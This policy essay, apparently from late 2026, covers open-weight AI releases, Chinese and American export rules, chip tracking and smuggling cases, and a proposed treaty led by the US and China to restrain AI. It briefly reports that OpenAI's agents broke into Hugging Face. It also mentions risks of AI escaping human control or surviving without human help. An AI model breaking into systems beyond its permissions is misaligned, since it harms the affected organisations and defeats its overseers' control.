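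*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter published by a group of technology companies in July, compares open weights to the open-source software that most of the internet runs on. More than 70 companies had signed it when CBS News described it. The signatories accept that open weights have "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban, partly because open weights let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Several of them sell chips or cloud computing, which cheap models make more valuable.

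Releasing weights also spreads power. The order of 12 June cut off Anthropic's customers in every country overnight, while people who had downloaded a model could keep using it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who own their models to free farmers, and people who depend on a company's permission to serfs. In January, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which a user running a model at home would never have given to OpenAI. Concentrating AI makes it easier to control, but it also worries people who do not trust whoever would be in control.

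In a post from Anthropic, Amodei writes that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that the company has never asked for a ban. But he doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

Open models probably help defenders more against software flaws than against pathogens. Developers could also give trusted defenders special access to closed models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Hugging Face case suggests that developers have to arrange this access before an emergency, with safeguards that do not block legitimate work.

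The reply about power is that owning a copy of a model is different from controlling the technology. People who run a model depend on its developer for the next version, and most of the best open models come from companies in one country. A second article in Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised Chinese equipment on which Ethiopia built its telephone network. Ethiopia regained some bargaining power only after years, and with the help of a rival supplier that was also Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because a user can keep running a model indefinitely, while the equipment needs the supplier's parts.

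Some proposals try to keep most of the benefits of public weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how open each release should be through a rigorous assessment of its risks, with no presumption for or against publication. The Manhattan Institute would have leading American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. These schemes would let thousands of actors run ordinary models while only a few ran the dangerous ones. They work only if every developer near the frontier takes part, since one that publishes an untested model defeats the purpose.

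### China's draft controls

Most of the leading publishers are Chinese, so China could slow the spread of open weights more than any other country could, but its government has reasons not to. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps make up for China's shortage of computing power and gives its chip makers models to design for. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech on 17 July. But nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring their release.

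In October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, a large model's core technology, including its weights, would come under the licence rules if the model met any of three thresholds: at least 10^26 FLOP of training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some recognised measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that applies to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security or the economy.

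By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four, including K3, had passed the second. A company could choose a parameter count just below the limit, though Alibaba has announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The draft is much less strict about publication than these thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public. The ministry also told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as companies filed for them. A company would not need a licence to sell foreigners answers from a restricted model, but it would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's machines.

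The ministry also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, in part, it said, because non-state actors might obtain it. Other governments could share this concern about how many actors can run such technology.

Companies have had to register planned exports of the listed technologies since the announcement. The consultation on the permanent rules closed on 15 November. On 20 November the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the list of technologies and the activities requiring registration were still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the rules a proposal, though the firm may have written it before the consultation closed.

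Analysts disagree about how to read the draft. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, sees it as a sign that China may be turning away from its long support for open models. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, calls the revision routine and stresses that the licences are automatic. Thorbecke takes a middle view in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is leaving the flow open while showing that it could close it. This seems the most plausible reading, because Beijing could stop granting the licences automatically.

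The draft may even speed up publication in the short run. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public would be exempt.

### The American position

The United States has no general limit on publishing weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. *The open weight paradox* recounts that the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks". The government withdrew the rule that May.

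Later policy has kept the exemption in other forms. In August 2026 the White House told companies about a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. People who had seen it said it covered closed American models with the strongest cyber capabilities but left out American open-weight models, at least until they make a breakthrough. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because an open model with the same abilities would be harder to correct after release.

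American officials worry more about who publishes model weights than about publication itself. The administration has considered sanctions against Chinese developers and restrictions on their models, but by mid-November it had imposed neither. Its latest idea, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, is to make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose that they use Chinese models. A November report by two Republican-led House committees recommended building up American open-weight developers, which Uren considers the report's best idea.

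*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, November 2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all. A government could probably stop large companies from using a banned model, since their staff, auditors and customers would notice. It would have much more trouble with individuals, and with companies in countries without a ban.

*Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written by Lopez Conte (2026) for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds that policy has not kept up with the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors. Neither China nor the United States, the two largest AI powers, is now trying to reduce the total number of actors able to run advanced AI. China wants to decide which of its models leave the country, and many in Washington want the world to run American open models instead of Chinese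 ones. If both succeed, strong published models will come from developers in two countries instead of mainly from those in one.

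## Ways to keep the number of capable actors small

Governments can influence how many actors are able to train or run advanced AI. They license chip exports, regulate companies on their territory, and could agree to limit research. If enforcement weakens as the number of actors grows, one could argue that governments should stop that growth while they still can. They could control chips, start with an agreement between a few powers, hold each government responsible for its own firms, and exclude or threaten everyone else.

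### Chips as a chokepoint

Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory used with those chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this concentration makes new chips fairly easy to track, because inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. New ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature, so the concentration probably won't disappear soon.

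Chips already sold are harder to find. To track a chip, its maker would record its serial number and buyer, and each later owner would report moving, selling or scrapping it. Future chips could also report their own location and stop working if they don't. One way to check the location is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a computer at a known place. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, since no signal travels faster than light.

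Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and giving them remote access instead, which would keep the chips in large data centres that inspectors can find. This would not affect people who run published models on hardware they already own.

Recent criminal cases suggest that a tracking system would have to deal with smuggling on a large scale. On 1 October 2026, American agents arrested the owner of a Californian computer company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, countries to which sellers could ship such chips without a licence, and that freight companies then moved the servers on.

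One order in that case was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips at that price. Running at half their peak speed, they could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in less than two months, which is Epoch's estimate of the computation used in the largest Chinese training runs. The actual computing power would be lower because some of the chips were older A100s.

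In another case, prosecutors say that servers worth $2.5 billion went to China through a company in Bangkok. The smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real servers and put them on dummies for inspectors to find (Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing more recent chips (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)).

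All of these are charges rather than convictions, and nobody knows how many smugglers escaped notice. Unnamed American officials believe that at least 115,000 restricted chips have reached China. That would be less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, which Stanford HAI put at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. But if the chips performed like H100s, they could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about 100 days. A tracking system could therefore account for 99% of the world's chips and still miss enough for one of the largest training runs so far. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the same share goes missing, about 380,000 chips will be missing a year later.

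Inspectors can also check whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the chips it buys. Officials say the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space that its purchases would have needed, and that Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a startup's plans to grow are no reason for suspicion.

The smuggling cases are a better guide to enforcement against outsiders than to enforcement within a joint agreement. American export controls target China, so the Chinese government has little reason to look for smuggled Nvidia chips. If China had signed an agreement to restrain AI and wanted it to last, its own police would be searching for them.

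The United States has responded to smuggling and remote access by widening its controls. In November 2026 it introduced a licence rule for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The same week it announced a declaration in which nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). Every additional country with large data centres gives smugglers another route, so the list will probably keep growing.

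Using a chokepoint against a rival also encourages the rival to build its own supply. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was developing its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If it catches up, there will be two supply chains, and two governments would have to cooperate to control the world's supply.

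### A treaty led by two powers

Tracking chips does little good unless governments agree on what chip owners may do with them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China on an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with power or leverage over AI could get seats later, but the council would stay small so it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join as ordinary members. They propose offering these countries security and access to permitted AI, and using sanctions where that is not enough.

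Police and intelligence agencies would first look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Owners would then have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. This limit covers memory as well as speed. Ten H200s, the smallest number that can hold the compressed weights of Kimi K3, are within the limit on speed, but their 1,410 gigabytes of memory exceed the 1,280 gigabytes of sixteen H100s. They would therefore need monitoring, although clusters just large enough for smaller models would not.

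Chips in different places count as one cluster if they work on a task together. Splitting a large training run among many small sites would therefore break the rules, but inspectors might not notice. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

The members would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Approved training runs could use only techniques from an official list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This may be feasible while people do the research, but governments could not interview millions of AI agents doing the same work. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate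 research.

The plan lets people keep using existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous, according to Barnett. That claim became harder to accept after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If an existing model turned out to be that dangerous, the members would have to monitor everyone able to run it, and the number of actors they monitor could rise from about a dozen to thousands.

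A bargain is easier to reach and enforce with only two parties, but the plan depends on whether both powers can bring their allies along. Barnett warns that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if more states stopped aligning with either power. A third country with its own chips and leading companies would probably demand a seat on the council, and a fourth might do the same.

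### Governments answering for their firms

In a nested arrangement, if Meta carried out an illegal training run, China would hold the American government responsible rather than punishing Meta directly. The American government would then deal with Meta.

Suppose twelve companies are able to train a forbidden model, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so despite its own government's controls. If these chances are independent, the yearly chance of at least one breach is about 11%. With 200 companies, it is about 87%. Nested enforcement limits how many parties have to trust and punish one another, but not how many can cheat. But a government held responsible for every breach would have a good reason to license only a few companies.

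Responsibility is also hard to assign. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre, China could be responsible for the company, Malaysia for the building and the United States for the chips. Each might leave enforcement to the others. A treaty could avoid this by always making the host government responsible, though some host governments would be too weak to inspect a data centre properly.

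A government can also claim that a company deceived it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether this is true. The treaty could remove this excuse by holding governments liable either way, but it would then punish some that had tried to prevent the breach.

Nesting does not help when the government itself is the violator. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes, and that honest states would then be unable to prove they were complying. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for overcoming this when they accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, but those treaties had two principal parties. Every additional state with secret facilities would have to let its rivals in, and would want to inspect their facilities in return.

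### Exclusion, sabotage and force

Countries that refused to sign the draft treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. This would do little to a country that makes its own chips and equipment. If a non-member still tried to build AI far more capable than humans, the members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues think a single success by a non-member would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

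In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A state might corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, cut the power to a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it.

Such a threat can be fairly credible between two rivals. If China believed that an American training run would give the United States a permanent advantage, it would have a strong motive to act, because it could not expect anyone else to stop the run. It would still have to discover the run in time, be able to damage it, and accept the risk of retaliation by a country with nuclear weapons.

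With more rivals, each may wait for another to act, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that a state loses 25 by stopping a violator, and that every state loses 100 if nobody stops it. If only one state is watching, it acts. If several are watching and each decides without consulting the others, then in the equilibrium where all behave alike, each acts just often enough that the others gain nothing by changing their behaviour. With two watchers, each holds back 25% of the time, so the violator escapes about 6% of the time. With ten watchers, each holds back 86% of the time and the violator escapes 21% of the time.

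A larger group may also attack by mistake more often. If each of ten states has a 5% chance in a given year of attacking a rival it wrongly believes is cheating, the chance of at least one mistaken attack that year is 40%. States could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on who investigates and who acts. The draft treaty includes a procedure for settling disputes, partly to avoid such attacks.

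Force works best against a few large targets. Saboteurs might disable a huge data centre, but they could not destroy thousands of small clusters or every copy of a published model. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish others. This seems plausible for the founders of an agreement, but less so for governments that joined under pressure. The threat of force would fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, because attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war worse than the violation.

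### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners learn to evade monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states will not enforce the rules |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips; developers can train across many small sites; research bans fail; society comes to depend on AI; international politics becomes less favourable |
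| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less computation; somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can survive without human help |

Most of the reversible losses are political, since governments can reverse their policies. The nearly irreversible ones mostly involve information, such as a more efficient way to train models, which nobody can make secret again once researchers have published it.

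The same is true of a model, even if its developer keeps it private. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and engineers save earlier versions. A developer could delete all of these and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy remained. Barnett therefore argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor who runs AI as well as who trains it. Such models include any that could greatly speed up research towards a more dangerous one, so developers might build one before it seemed threatening in itself.

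These ratings are one person's judgement, and some could reasonably be different. For example, Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but adds that a wide enough spread might be effectively irreversible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is also an author of the draft treaty, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

If a restraint allowed algorithms to improve, missing chips would become more dangerous as they aged, even though some would fail. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing and 10% of those still working fail each year. After three years, 729 are left. If the computation needed for a dangerous model has meanwhile fallen threefold each year, those 729 can do what about 19,700 could have done at the start.

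No one knows how many chips can go missing, or how far algorithms can improve, before restraint becomes impossible. Barnett concludes from this uncertainty that governments should act early, and recommends tracking chips, making developers report what their models can do, and keeping chip factories in few countries. This argument would justify early action at almost any date, so it is most persuasive for measures that governments could drop with little loss if the danger turned out smaller than they feared. Tracking chips probably meets that test, but a ban on research does not.

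### How a restraint ends

Restraint that lasts too long also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. Finke examined how eight treaties or groups of treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None of them includes conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on computation. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues would instead keep their restrictions until researchers had a record of success in making AI safe over several years, which could take decades.

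The number of capable actors could grow a great deal in five years. Finke assumes the agreement would limit only computation, so algorithms would keep improving and many more actors might be ready to build dangerous models on the day it expired. Finke adds that developers who expected it to expire could use the final months to prepare.

Outsiders can cause an agreement to end even if the parties have kept it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, partly because the number of countries that might fire missiles seemed likely to grow. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting its people against future attacks by terrorists or "rogue states".

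If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. Members could therefore bind themselves more firmly if they kept outsiders from becoming capable.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the training of AI models. Their main agreements so far concern communication and military use. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). By mid-November their mechanism for warning each other was not yet working, and officials relied largely on direct contact between senior figures.

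After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also said they would create joint safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

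These talks are some evidence that a founding pair could exist. But Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, which is almost the opposite of a joint limit. China also has leverage through its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of the ban was due to expire in late November. Each government is using its chokepoints against the other, so neither can yet rely on the other's help to control the rest of the world.

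The US government's control over American companies is also weak. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Outside auditors will test these controls, and a board committee will make sure the company fixes any problems.

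Trump called the accord morally binding, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not seem to apply to the rest of the industry. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cites a report concluding that Washington will depend on the companies' own assurances until it can assess advanced models independently. If China asked the United States to prove that no American company was secretly training a forbidden model, the accord would give the government little evidence to offer.

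The accord covers most of the leading American developers and the most important designer of AI chips. If Congress made the accord's audits compulsory and added a limit on computation, it could become the American half of a nested arrangement. Trump has said he opposes any global regulation that would stifle AI. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and at least one Democrat has called for a ban on AI far more capable than humans.

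Of these methods, chip controls have gone furthest. In November Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. Such a ban would keep more chips where the American government could inspect them. Many other countries would have to rent computing power from the United States or build their own data centres without American companies.

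### When the enforcers become a ruler

If two governments control the chips, write the rules and decide who has broken them, they can still punish each other, but the other 190 or so countries cannot punish either of them. The pair would in effect rule those countries. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could also agree to loosen the rules for themselves, and nobody else could stop them.

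The pair would remain rivals, which gives outsiders some protection. Either could expose the other's cheating or offer better terms to third countries. This protection would disappear if the two colluded, or if one fell so far behind that it could no longer threaten the other. With only one effective enforcer, enforcement would no longer be distributed.

Outsiders could object that they had given up a valuable technology without a vote. They could also suspect the enforcers of using inspections to steal secrets or hold back competitors. Asked in November about the American-led declaration on supply chains, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Brazil or India could object in the same way to a council of the United States and China. Finke warns that some actors may try to keep an agreement going even after safe development becomes possible. The enforcers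 would have an obvious motive to do this if the rules protected their lead.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious argument for some agreement, but it does not justify limiting the council to two members.

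A larger council need not be slower if it can act without unanimity. Suppose each member has an independent 10% chance of opposing a necessary change. If every member has a veto, a council of two will block the change 19% of the time and a council of ten 65% of the time. If seven votes out of ten are enough, the larger council will block it only about 1% of the time. The ozone treaty has a similar voting rule, but the United States and China would probably refuse to be outvoted on a matter they considered vital to their security.

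The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all have companies that the chip industry would struggle to replace, so the founders would need their cooperation and might have to give them seats. Other countries outside the founding group, which have no such companies, have less to bargain with. They could ask for guaranteed access to permitted models and for the restrictions to expire on a fixed date unless a majority of all members renews them.
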